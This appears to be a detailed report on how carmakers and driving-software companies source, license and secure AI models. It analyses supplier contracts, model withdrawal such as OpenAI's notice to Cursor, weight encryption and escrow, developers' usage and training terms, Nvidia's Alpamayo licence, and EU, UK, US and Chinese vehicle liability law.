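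Denar.mk's *„Mercedes-Benz“ се потпира на „Wayve“ за да ги стигне кинеските конкуренти*, a Macedonian summary of Financial Times reporting, says some engineers at Nissan, another Wayve customer, fear that the AI's decisions will be hard to explain, which could make it harder to establish what caused an incident and who is responsible. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, replies that the company has tools to measure results and check the system's capabilities, and that the technology complies with current regulations. This only partly answers the concern, because measurements can show how often a system brakes too late without showing why it did so in one crash.

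Kendall also argues that a system used by several carmakers will improve faster than one built by a single carmaker. That is plausible because a shared system can learn from more cars, but an error in it could also reach several brands at once. Nissan is developing its own Level 4 system in parallel, which would leave it with engineers able to judge what a supplier delivers.

Suppliers differ in how much they promise to reveal. Applied Intuition sells its driving system as a "white-box platform", a term that normally means the customer can see how a product works. That could mean access to the source code, the weights, the training data or only detailed logs. A carmaker should have the supplier state in writing which of these it will provide.

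A licence usually covers only a finished system, but under an agreement from December 2026, PlusAI, a US developer of software for driverless trucks, is licensing both its driving system and its development tools to T2, a Japanese autonomous trucking company. The driving system, SuperDrive, is a Level 4 system that already hauls paid freight in Texas with a safety driver aboard. PlusAI built it with the development tools, called HyperFoundry, which can include driving data, labelling tools, foundation models and simulators. T2 is to use HyperFoundry to train, test and validate trucks for Japan.

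T2 may therefore be able to retrain the software it buys, unlike most customers for a complete system. How much it can retrain depends on terms that the companies have not published. PlusAI has not disclosed who developed the foundation models in the package, whether T2 receives their weights, or whether T2 keeps the tools if the licence ends. If T2 kept the driving software but lost the tools, it could still run its trucks but could not fix problems in their software.

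### Vehicle control and the frontier laboratories

None of the agreements reviewed gives a driving company an outside frontier laboratory's model for controlling a vehicle. A frontier laboratory is a developer of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The list of agreements is incomplete, and private ones may exist. Waymo's use of Gemini comes closest, but Waymo and Google belong to the same group. Alpamayo is made for driving and open to outside companies, but its developer, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker rather than a frontier laboratory.

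Tesla and xAI are a less clear-cut case. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, but Tesla is a separate company with its own public shareholders. InsideEVs reports that Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, and according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi's real advantage won't be the ride service*, Tesla later converted its stake into SpaceX shares. Analytics Insight's *Tesla Reports $573M Revenue From Sales To Elon Musk’s xAI And SpaceX* cites a Tesla filing that also lists $4 million in payments to xAI for commercial and consulting services. These figures don't show whether either company could withdraw Grok from Tesla's cars.

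Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) describes Grok as a voice assistant in Tesla's cars, separate from the Full Self-Driving software. The version that xAI began releasing in June has 1.5 trillion weights. These would take up 750 GB even at half a byte each, so the car presumably reaches the model over a network. Teslarati reports that in Tesla's robotaxis, Grok can order a passenger's dinner while Tesla's own software drives.

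That separation may narrow. In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it" to a customer who wanted to direct Full Self-Driving by speech, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. With this feature, a driver might tell the car to turn left at the next stop sign or park away from other vehicles. Grok would become an onboard adviser, and a misheard instruction could change the car's route. Musk had said in June that the feature would take about three months, but no report of its release had turned up by early December.

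Chinese carmakers are harder to assess from announcements. None of the agreements reviewed supplies a Chinese carmaker with an outside developer's base model for driving. But a carmaker can download an open model such as Qwen without negotiating an agreement, so it would have none to announce. The public evidence is better on complete systems, which some Chinese companies sell abroad. Lambert (2026), in *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers*, reports that the carmaker XPeng wants to license its driving and cabin software to more companies after its deal with Volkswagen. The law may restrict where a carmaker can use Chinese-linked software.

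### When a supplier or customer ends the relationship

The best public example of a developer withdrawing a hosted model involves Cursor, a coding tool that offers its users models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12.

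OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains why OpenAI decided to cancel its contract with Cursor. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It had no complaint about Cursor's team, which it praised. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for. During that time, Cursor was to receive none of OpenAI's newer models.

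Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor, Euronext reports. A coding tool that already offers several models can quickly move its users to another one. A driving company would also benefit from having a second supplier, but it would have to test the replacement model before relying on it.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the deadline and announced a new agreement on December 2, according to The Standard (2026). The agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and it includes OpenAI's newest models. The threat of a cutoff had lasted 96 days. A driving company in the same position would have had to start preparing a replacement long before it learned that its access would continue.

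Customers can also end the contract. In July 2026, comma.ai, which makes the aftermarket computer used in DrivingBench, banned Anthropic as a vendor. This ban and the dispute over Cursor show that access can end for reasons unrelated to how well a model works, although neither concerned software that drives a vehicle. Engineers who have built a labelling tool around one model have to replace that model whichever side ends the contract.

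### A car's service life against 76 days' notice

Developers also retire hosted models because they have newer ones, and their retirement policies set the notice period. OpenAI's 76 days came from a contract cancellation, but the same calculation applies when a model is retired.

If a carmaker builds one model of car for 6 years and each car stays on the road for 15, the last car leaves service 21 years after the first sale. That is about 7,670 days, or roughly 100 times the notice period.

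The effect of losing access to a hosted model depends on the model's job. If it is an onboard adviser, every car loses its advice on the same day, and any safety argument that relied on that advice no longer holds. If it is a teacher, the cars keep driving as before, and the company runs into trouble when it prepares the next update.

In an invented example, the company needs 3 weeks to choose a new teacher, 4 to label its recordings again, 4 to distil a new student, 12 to test it and 6 to get it approved. That adds up to 29 weeks, or 203 days, so the new student is ready 127 days after the old teacher becomes unavailable. If engineers discover during those 127 days that the existing student handles stopped school buses badly, they can't get more examples from the old teacher.

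To prepare for this, the company can store the teacher's full probabilities as well as its top answers when the teacher first processes the recordings, if the developer's terms allow it. It can also keep a second teacher tested and ready, and ask for at least 203 days' notice. But no developer is likely to promise 21 years of hosting, so the company needs the weights if a model has to stay the same for the life of the car.

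### What the developer risks by handing over weights

Developers have reason to refuse, because anyone who owns a car can take its computer apart and may be able to copy the model. A student model with 4 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 2 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick. A fleet of 3,000 taxis carries 3,000 copies, and a thief would need to steal only one. Distillation limits the loss, since the large teacher model never leaves the server, but the student may still contain much of what made the driving software valuable.

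A developer that delivers the weights can also no longer see how customers use the model, and has to rely on the contract and on what the customer chooses to report. A developer that hosts the model can record requests, block forbidden uses and cut off a customer. OpenAI's doubts about SpaceX concerned a model on servers, where OpenAI could still switch off access. A developer with similar doubts would have more reason to refuse to deliver weights.

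Hosting can also be safer, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can replace the model for everyone at once, whereas delivered copies keep the flaw until each customer replaces its copy. But an unannounced correction can also change behaviour that the driving company has already tested.

Finally, rivals can copy a model without stealing its weights. A competitor can buy a car, record what its cameras see and which path it takes, and train its own model on the recordings. At ten paths a second, an hour of driving yields 36,000 examples, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical. The competitor sees only the path the car took, not the probabilities the model gave to the possible paths, so each example contains less information than in ordinary distillation. Encryption cannot prevent this copying, because the car's behaviour is visible whenever it drives.

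### Encrypted storage and secure hardware

Encryption partly protects the weights. The company scrambles the file before it reaches the vehicle, and the car's computer unscrambles it with a secret key at start-up, so a thief who removes only the storage chip gets nothing useful. But the computer needs readable weights to run the model, so an unscrambled copy exists somewhere in the car while it is driving, and the key has to be in the car too. Giving every car a different key stops a thief from using one car's key to open the files in other cars. It does not help once a readable copy has leaked, because all the cars carry the same weights.

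Secure hardware makes the key harder to reach. A protected part of the chip holds the key and releases it only after checking a digital signature on the car's software. Some processors also encrypt the contents of memory and decrypt them only inside the chip. This hardware also lets the car send the developer a signed report of its software version, which restores a little of the lost oversight.

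An attacker with enough time may still get past the protection, for example by measuring the chip's power use or disturbing its voltage at the right moment. A flaw in the chip's design may also be impossible to fix with a software update, and the car could stay on the road with it for years. For a planner, the protection must be fast enough to leave time for braking.

These protections can cause safety problems. If the signature check fails by mistake, the planner doesn't load. The car must then refuse to set off, and if the failure comes after a restart in traffic, something else has to bring it to a safe stop. A developer that can cancel keys remotely can also withdraw the model from cars already on the road. The contract should at least forbid withdrawal while a car is moving, and preferably until a tested replacement is in place. It should also give crash investigators access to the model,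 since hardware designed to prevent theft can lock them out.

### Escrow

Escrow addresses the customer's fear of losing the model. The developer deposits the weights with a third party, which releases them to the customer only after agreed events, such as the developer's bankruptcy or the end of support. Until then, the developer keeps control of the model.

Depositing the model's weights with a third party works best for private licences and complete driving systems. A developer that offers only hosted access because it won't release its weights may also refuse to deposit them. If it agrees, somebody could also steal them from the third party.

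The customer may also receive a file it cannot use. To run and update a driving model, the customer needs the code that prepares the camera images, the training recordings, the tests, suitable computers and people who understand them. It also needs a licence to change and run the model after the release. If the developer updates the model every month but deposits a copy only once a year, the released version may be almost a year out of date. The two sides may disagree about whether the event that triggers the release has happened, and a bankruptcy court may delay the release.

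The list of release events needs care because suppliers change. In January 2026, PlusAI planned to go public by merging with Churchill Capital Corp IX, but by December it planned to merge with Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp instead. Nothing suggests that this affected T2. But a customer planning for many years of service should decide beforehand whether a new owner, a failed stock-market listing or the closure of one product line would trigger release.

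In the invented driverless-taxi project, the driving-software company started from an open model, so it needs no escrow for the base model. Because licence terms can change between downloads, the company keeps the weights together with the licence that applied on the day it downloaded them. Nvidia, for example, first released its earlier Alpamayo models for research and later extended the commercial licence to the whole family. The driving-software company also records a checksum, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

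The carmaker is in a weaker position because it depends on the driving-software company for the fine-tuned teacher, the student and the runtime check. It asks the company to deposit all of them with a third party, along with the recordings, code and tests. Once a year, the carmaker's engineers use a copy of the deposit to rebuild the student on empty machines and compare its driving with that of the version in the cars. If something is missing, they find out while the people who built the system are still there to supply it.

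## What the model developers' standard terms allow and exclude

The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bars using Llama 3, a language model from Facebook's parent company Meta, to operate "transportation technologies" where there is a risk of death or injury. Anyone can download the model's weights and install them in a car, so a driving company can have the weights but not permission to use them for driving.

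Standard terms are the conditions a developer offers every customer before any negotiation. Clauses on human control limit what a model may do in a moving car, and clauses on training limit its use as a labeller, simulator, critic or teacher. In the hypothetical driverless-taxi project, the large model is used only to train the small planner, so whether the company could replace its open model with a hosted one depends largely on the training clauses. The terms are often ambiguous, and a company that relies on a favourable reading should ask the developer to confirm it in writing.

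### Human review in a driverless car

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban includes any step that materially affects a person's safety. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas include "product safety components" but not vehicles. However, the list is open-ended and a car's path affects the safety of people nearby, so on a plain reading the clause covers a model that plans the path.

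A year earlier, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) applied to high-stakes "decisions". A driving company could have argued that a steering command, unlike refusing a loan, is not a decision about a person. That argument is much harder to make under the later version, which includes the word "actions".

OpenAI does not define human review. If it means that a person must approve each path before the car follows it, no driverless taxi can comply, because the planner proposes several paths a second. At 17 mph, the car would travel 7.6 metres while a reviewer spent one second on a single path. A driver supervising a Level 2 system comes closer to human review, but watching the car and correcting it afterwards is more supervision than review.

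OpenAI's standard policy probably doesn't allow its models to plan the path of a driverless car. OpenAI's definition lists individual steps, such as decisions, transactions and submissions, which suggests that a person should review each one. The company could argue that its engineers reviewed the software before release, but the wording barely allows this, by letting "without human review" refer to the automation as a whole. A model might still be used for slower decisions that a person can check. For example, if it suggested turning around because of a burning vehicle ahead, the car could wait while a remote employee confirmed the new route.

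OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. An exception for the driving-software company might therefore not extend to the taxi operator.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets conditions for any hardware that acts on its models' output without human approval and can steer, accelerate, brake or navigate a vehicle on a road or near people. A qualified person must be able to observe the vehicle and stop it at any time. The vehicle must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when the connection to Anthropic fails. Any operating limits, such as a top speed, must work independently of the model's output. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document.

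The DrivingBench trials took place before this version took effect, but their set-up came close to meeting it. A researcher was ready to brake, the car braked automatically when no command arrived, and its speed was capped. The set-up fits OpenAI's clause less well, because nobody reviewed commands before the car carried them out.

For a driverless taxi, the qualified person would have to work remotely, and Anthropic's wording doesn't require anyone to sit in the car. The wording is less clear on whether one person may watch twenty cars. If each car needed its own supervisor, a fleet of 3,000 taxis would need 3,000 people on duty when all the cars were running. "At any time" is also hard to guarantee over a mobile network. In a tunnel, the car could lose its connection to both its supervisor and the hosted model, and would have to reach a safe state without either.

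A remote supervisor who can stop a car may still stop it too late. If the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a child and press a button, a car at 17 mph travels 15 metres in that time. Anthropic states that its conditions do not replace vehicle safety law or certification.

Anthropic exempts waypoints that a qualified person reviews before the equipment follows them. This could help engineers planning a closed-track test, but not a taxi in traffic. Anthropic also exempts monitoring that controls nothing, which on a plain reading includes a critic that grades recorded drives. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements of the time to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. The current conditions apply to anyone who controls such equipment, so a driving-software company can't avoid them by selling only to carmakers.

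### Google's and Meta's exclusions for transport

The hardware safety section of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) covers models "that can be used to control robots or other robotic hardware". Customers agree not to use these models for safety-critical work, even under supervision, and Google names transportation as an example of such work. Google also warns that the models may behave unpredictably and that customers operate their hardware entirely at their own risk.

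Google calls these models "Robotics Models", which suggests a particular product line. But the definition, read literally, could include any model capable of controlling a machine, and DrivingBench showed that a general-purpose model can control a car. A customer planning to use an ordinary Gemini model as an onboard adviser should ask Google which models it means.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is less of an obstacle to using models in driving software. It requires human supervision for automated decisions that harm individual rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Driving isn't among the examples, and a braking command has little in common with decisions in those areas.

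Customers who get Google's models through its cloud business have different contracts. An agreement between Google and US public-sector customers forbids using the services for "High Risk Activities". A cloud customer would need to check the definition in its own agreement to see whether this includes driving. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit unfinished products to evaluation and testing unless Google permits more in writing. A driving company could compare such a product with its present labeller, but would need that permission to label recordings for a planner it intends to sell.

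Meta's clause covers earlier stages of development than Google's hardware clause. Meta forbids users even to help plan or develop activities that could kill or injure people, and its examples include operating transportation technologies. That would appear to rule out using Llama as a teacher model to train a path planner, even if Llama never runs in the car. Meta makes no exception for activities that lower the overall risk, so the clause seems to apply even to cars that are safer than human drivers, since those cars can still injure people.

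Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause. It also denies companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. A carmaker in Munich could not license such a model even to sort photographs of damaged bumpers, although it could be an end user of another company's product that contained one. Meta now also offers newer models called Muse, whose terms a customer would need to read separately.

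Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have their own terms. A company should look for the clauses on human control, training and liability before using one of their models, because the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta differ too much from one another to predict what another developer's terms contain.

### Training a driving model on another model's output

OpenAI's rules on training cover nearly all the offline jobs. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to supply training material for "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models or services. OpenAI counts labels, scores, rankings, corrections, reinforcement learning environments and data selection as training material, so the rule covers the work of a labeller, a critic and a simulator. It also covers distillation.

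The ban also applies to work done for or through someone else. If a carmaker pays a labelling company that uses an OpenAI model, the ban can apply to both, so the carmaker should ask which models its suppliers use.

OpenAI's ban on training with its outputs then covers a driving model only if the model is intended as a substitute for OpenAI's products. A small planner that turns camera images into waypoints does not appear to be one, because it can't write or answer questions and OpenAI is not known to sell a driving system. OpenAI explains the ban by saying that training on outputs can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. That is a minor concern for a model that can only draw paths.

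However, GPT-6 Astra completed the DrivingBench course, so OpenAI could argue that driving is something its models do. Its argument would be stronger if a company used an OpenAI model as an onboard adviser and then trained a student model to replace it. A company that used OpenAI's labels to train its own labeller, so that it could stop paying for them, would be building a substitute under almost any reading of the terms.

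Older OpenAI documents used a different test. A 2025 copy of its services agreement barred customers from using output to develop models that "compete" with its products, except under a "Permitted Exception". The earlier *Business terms* let customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that they did not distribute or sell them. An in-house labeller could fit that exception, but a planner in a taxi could not, because it mainly outputs a path and the driving-software company delivers it to a carmaker. Exceptions in a customer's agreement still override OpenAI's present policy, so the driving-software company has to check its own agreement.

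Anthropic's ban is broader, since its Usage Policy forbids customers to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, whether or not the new model competes with its own. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers ownership of the outputs and prohibit only the training of competing models, but they also require customers to follow the Usage Policy. The safer reading is that a driving company needs authorisation before it trains a planner on Claude's outputs, even though it owns them. ConductAtlas publishes a machine-generated analysis of the policy that describes the ban as covering "competing" models, but the clause does not contain that word. A driving company that relied on the analysis might think it needed no authorisation.

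Customers may still fine-tune Anthropic's models where it offers this service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exempt this training from the ban if it is solely for the customer's use of the service. Fine-tuning could produce a hosted model that labels data better, but the exemption does not cover a separate model that runs in a car.

Google's terms fall between OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google forbids customers to develop models that compete with its services, and a path planner probably doesn't compete with them. But customers also may not "extract or replicate" any component of the services, including the models. Google could argue that distillation replicates part of the teacher model. A few thousand labels checked by people would be easier to defend than a copy of the model's answers to every recording.

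Google's data terms can also depend on whether a company pays. If an engineer tests Gemini's unpaid service with street recordings, Google may use the recordings to improve its products, and human reviewers may see them. Google does not use recordings sent through the paid service for that purpose. It applies the paid service's data rules to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

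To switch to a hosted teacher model, the driverless-taxi project would therefore have to ask Anthropic for authorisation or rely on an interpretation of OpenAI's or Google's terms. That interpretation might well be right, but if OpenAI or Google disagreed after the taxis had entered service, the company would have to retrain the student model to remove what it had learned.

### Liability and notice

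Anthropic offers its services "as is" and leaves customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose. It excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. In DrivingBench, Claude Fable 5.1's three attempts cost $3.95. A customer who spent only that much in a year could normally recover no more than $3.95 from Anthropic. For services in beta, Anthropic limits its own liability to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

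The limit does not apply when one side has promised to cover claims against the other. Suppose a company lets a Claude model steer taxis with nobody able to stop them, and an injured cyclist sues Anthropic. The company must generally defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, because the claim relates to a use that broke the policy. The law determines what the cyclist can claim, whatever the companies have agreed between themselves.

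In return, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that authorised use of its services, or the data used to train its models, infringed someone's intellectual property. This protection excludes claims that arise because the customer modified the output or combined it with other technology, and a driving company does both when it uses the model's labels to build a planner.

Standard contracts can also end or change quickly. Anthropic may end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and may suspend access if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the usage rules. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. In the earlier example, a company needed 203 days to replace its teacher model and release a new student model, so 30 days' notice would leave it without the old teacher for the last 173 days.

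OpenAI announced its current policy on October 21, 30 days before it took effect. Its change log has 14 entries since February 2021. Google (2026) lists 11 dates in the first seven months of 2026 on which it changed the terms for particular cloud services, though many of the changes had nothing to do with AI. A company should save the terms that applied when it labelled each set of recordings, because years later they may be its only evidence that the work was allowed. It can also negotiate terms that change less often.

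### Alpamayo's licence

Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super under OpenMDW-1.1, a short licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted the licence text on the foundation's behalf to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which decides whether licences meet its definition of open source.

The licence lets users deal in the model and related materials "without restriction", under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Anyone who passes on any part of these materials must include the licence and any applicable notices of copyright and origin. Users may do what they like with the model's outputs. Dolan explains that ordinary open-source licences generally don't cover outputs, while commercial developers often restrict them.

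The driverless-taxi company can therefore fine-tune the model, distil it into a student model and sell that to a carmaker without asking Nvidia. The company may have to include the licence with the student if the student contains any of the original materials. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs may contain none, but one made by cutting down the teacher's weights probably contains some. Including the licence takes almost no effort, so the company may as well do it in both cases.

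This freedom is recent. Nvidia released the Alpamayo 1 weights on December 3, 2025 under a non-commercial licence and offered commercial licences on request (model card, *Alpamayo 1*, 2025). The accompanying code already had a permissive licence, so a company could have the right to sell the code but not the model it ran. Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super eight months later and allowed commercial use from the start.

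Nvidia has since extended commercial permission to the older models. But a company that trained a student model on Alpamayo 1 when only research was allowed should check with Nvidia that the new permission covers the earlier work. It is simpler to do this before the student model is deployed in taxis than to settle a dispute afterward.

The providers give no warranty that the model is accurate, fit for any purpose or free of hidden defects, and they accept no liability. The licence makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights, obtaining consents and carrying out due diligence.

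That is a lot to leave to the user, because Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Super on more than a billion images from about 115,000 hours of driving video. Even if a company using the model had all the images, it would need almost 32 years to look at each one for a second. It can realistically check its own recordings, ask Nvidia about the rest and write down what remains unknown.

In the model card, Nvidia also asks for testing that the licence does not require. It says that a model built into a larger system needs further testing with data from its intended use. It calls testing both the individual parts and the whole system "essential", following the V-model, a development method that pairs each design step with a matching test. Both Alpamayo cards contain this advice in the same words, so it did not change with the move to commercial use.

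A company that skipped tests the developer called essential would not lose its licence to use the model, but it would struggle to justify the decision after a crash. Nvidia's own checks do not replace those tests, because its model card covers the large model on a data-centre chip and contains no evidence about a smaller model trained to imitate it and run on a taxi's computer.

### The dispute over lawsuits

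A user who sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement by the licensed materials loses all rights under OpenMDW-1.1, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 applied this rule only to patents. The extension to copyright led to an argument during the OSI's review in August 2026.

Pamela Chestek, a lawyer, objected that copyright, unlike a patent, can be infringed only by copying. A programmer whose code a model developer had deliberately copied would have to choose between suing and keeping the model. Chestek considered this contrary to open-source principles, because the innocent party would suffer for the other side's deliberate act.

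Dolan replied that the programmer could still sue and win damages or a ban on distributing the model, but could not keep using the model under the licence during the lawsuit. Dolan compared doing both to the conduct of SCO, a software company that kept distributing the Linux kernel while claiming that the kernel infringed SCO's rights. Dolan also argued that a wronged programmer would be unlikely to want to keep using the model and could choose from many others.

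That last argument is weak for a driving company, which can't quickly replace the planner in its taxis, though it may hold for a programmer with a chatbot. If the company finds its own published mapping code among the materials released with the model and sues, it loses the right to use the teacher for its next update. It may also lose the right to distribute the student, if the student contains part of the licensed materials. The same rule applies if the company sues another user, such as a rival, over the model.

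The extent of the loss is uncertain. Richard Fontana, another participant in the review, pointed out that the licence does not clearly define which materials belong together. A claim about one model might end a user's rights to documents for another. Nvidia also uses OpenMDW-1.1 for its Cosmos models, the family that Alpamayo 2 Super's backbone comes from. A company using both should find out whether a dispute over one could affect its rights to the other.

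The second argument was over the words "solely responsible". Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, warned that a developer could read them as a duty to clear the rights to all the training material, which no user could fulfil, and then end the licence for breach. Dolan answered that the paragraph only allocates risk and that only a lawsuit terminates the licence. Dolan's reading seems better, because the clause doesn't require anyone to do anything and the widely used Apache licence contains similar wording. But Dolan accepted that criticism of the drafting was probably fair and offered to publish an explanation.

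A clearer future version of the licence would not automatically help Alpamayo's users, because released models stay under the licence text they came with. Nvidia could settle the point for its own model by confirming in writing that it reads the paragraph as Dolan does.

### The terms side by side

The table shows how the documents apply to onboard driving and to training a model for it. Where the wording is ambiguous, the table gives the more cautious reading.

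| Terms | Permits | Forbids | Disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | High-stakes actions with human review; other uses under an approved exception | Planning a driverless car's path without human review; training substitutes for OpenAI's models | No warranty or liability terms in the policies themselves |
| Anthropic, usage policy and commercial terms | Driving if a qualified person can stop the car, it reaches a safe state when the connection fails, and its limits are independent of the model | Driving without these safeguards; training any model on outputs without authorisation | Nearly all warranties; most liability above 12 months' fees |
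| Google, Gemini API terms | Robotics models outside safety-critical work | Robotics models in safety-critical transport; developing competing models; replicating Google's models | Safety and performance of robotics models on the customer's hardware |
| Meta, Llama 3 and 4 policies | Jobs unrelated to operating vehicles | Operating vehicles, or helping to develop that use, where people could be hurt; Llama 4 multimodal models for companies based in the EU | No warranty or liability terms in the policies themselves |
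| OpenMDW-1.1, for Alpamayo 2 Super | Onboard use, changes, distillation and sale, with the licence and notices attached where required | No use of the model; but suing over its patents or copyright ends the licence | All warranties and liability, as far as the law allows; users must clear rights themselves |

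## Duties that the law fixes whatever the contract says

Nvidia's licence for Alpamayo 2 Super leaves the risk with the user, but it binds only those who accept it. It therefore does not bind a cyclist injured by a driverless taxi, or the authority that decides whether the taxi may use the road.

The large markets agree fairly closely on which company must show that a vehicle is safe. They differ more on whether a victim or a regulator can take action against the developer of the base model.

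| Jurisdiction | Who must show that the vehicle is safe | Who must act when it is not | Can the law reach the model developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The manufacturer, to an approval authority | The manufacturer | Yes, for duties about the model itself; for injuries, only if the model counts as a defective product or component |
| United Kingdom | The manufacturer, and the company that takes legal responsibility for the self-driving feature | That company; also the operator if nobody in the car is in charge | Mostly through later claims by insurers |
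| United States | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | The vehicle manufacturer, sometimes with the equipment manufacturer | Possibly, as an equipment manufacturer or under state law |
| China | The carmaker, to the industry ministry | The carmaker | Mostly through later claims by whoever paid the victim |

### Why most of the AI Act does not apply to cars

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, and a model that plans a car's path looks like an obvious example.

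Yet those requirements don't apply to it directly. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in two sections, and Section B includes the two main vehicle regulations, 2018/858 on approval and 2019/2144 on general safety (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 2(2) applies only the classification rule, a new article on road testing and the Act's final provisions to high-risk systems in Section B products. The current wording comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026.

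The final provisions leave the matter to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The Commission's *Article 109* contains this instruction for the general safety regulation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the equivalent for the approval regulation.

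That is a weak instruction, and it sets no deadline for cars. The July amendment also moved machinery into Section B, but it required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

From August 2028, Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system into a lift, for example, to have a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access it needs. Even a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under an open-source licence has to make such an agreement. Article 2(2) does not extend this duty to vehicles, so a carmaker has to negotiate for the same information.

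More of the Act may apply to a cabin assistant than to the planner. Article 2(2) excludes only high-risk systems from the ordinary rules, and since July a system used solely for convenience or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component. An assistant that only suggests restaurants therefore stays under the ordinary rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. But a system whose failure would endanger people is still a safety component. An assistant that could switch off the headlights on a dark road might count as one, so software that blocks the command could affect the assistant's legal classification as well as its safety.

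The new Article 60a lets each EU country choose whether to allow tests of AI-equipped vehicles in real traffic. A country that allows them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a test plan with the national authority.

### Approval before sale in the EU

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type and its documents. Once it approves the type, the manufacturer may sell vehicles that match it. The law defines the manufacturer as the company responsible to the authority for the approval and for the conformity of every vehicle built under it, even if another company made the part that failed. If its vehicles turn out to be dangerous, the manufacturer must inform the authorities and correct the problem.

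The EU has had special rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, which limit registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) started lifting the limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Under the limit, a fleet as large as the 3,067 units in NHTSA's Waymo investigation would have to be registered across three different years if all its cars were of one type.

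The same regulation now requires the manufacturer to extend the main requirements for its safety management system, the procedures by which it finds and controls risks, to any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the driving system. It must do this through "arrangements", which can be contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system.

This is hard to apply to a downloaded model. Nvidia plainly contributed to the planner that the invented taxi company distils from Nvidia's weights, but the companies' only arrangement is a public licence. The carmaker could argue that the weights are raw material, which the driving-software company's own quality management covers. An authority could reply that nobody has shown how the developer controlled the risks in training. The regulation does not mention base models, so the carmaker should raise the question with the authority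 before development is finished.

For valet parking, the regulation makes the manufacturer "the sole responsible" for meeting the technical requirements, even if third parties help run the system. A contract can still require a supplier to reimburse the manufacturer.

Level 2 systems follow a different approval route, which does not limit the number of vehicles. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, brings driver control assistance into ordinary whole-vehicle approval. Wayve's software for Mercedes-Benz, which a driver must supervise, would presumably follow this route.

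### What a model developer owes under the AI Act

Article 2(2) of the Act is about systems, so it does not remove the duties that the Act attaches to general-purpose models. The developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the duties about the model, and the company that integrates it is responsible for the system.

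These duties are of limited help to a driving company, because a developer can meet them without testing how its model reacts to a child behind a parked car. Free, open-source models are also exempt from the documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as carrying "systemic risk".

A developer can lose that exemption by making money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the example of dual licensing, where commercial users must pay. Nvidia's original licence for Alpamayo 1 resembles this, but its licence for Alpamayo 2 Super does not.

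Alpamayo may not legally be a general-purpose model, because Nvidia adapted it to one field. The Cosmos model that its backbone comes from is more likely to qualify. A driving company that wants documentation should therefore ask for it rather than assume that the Act entitles the company to it.

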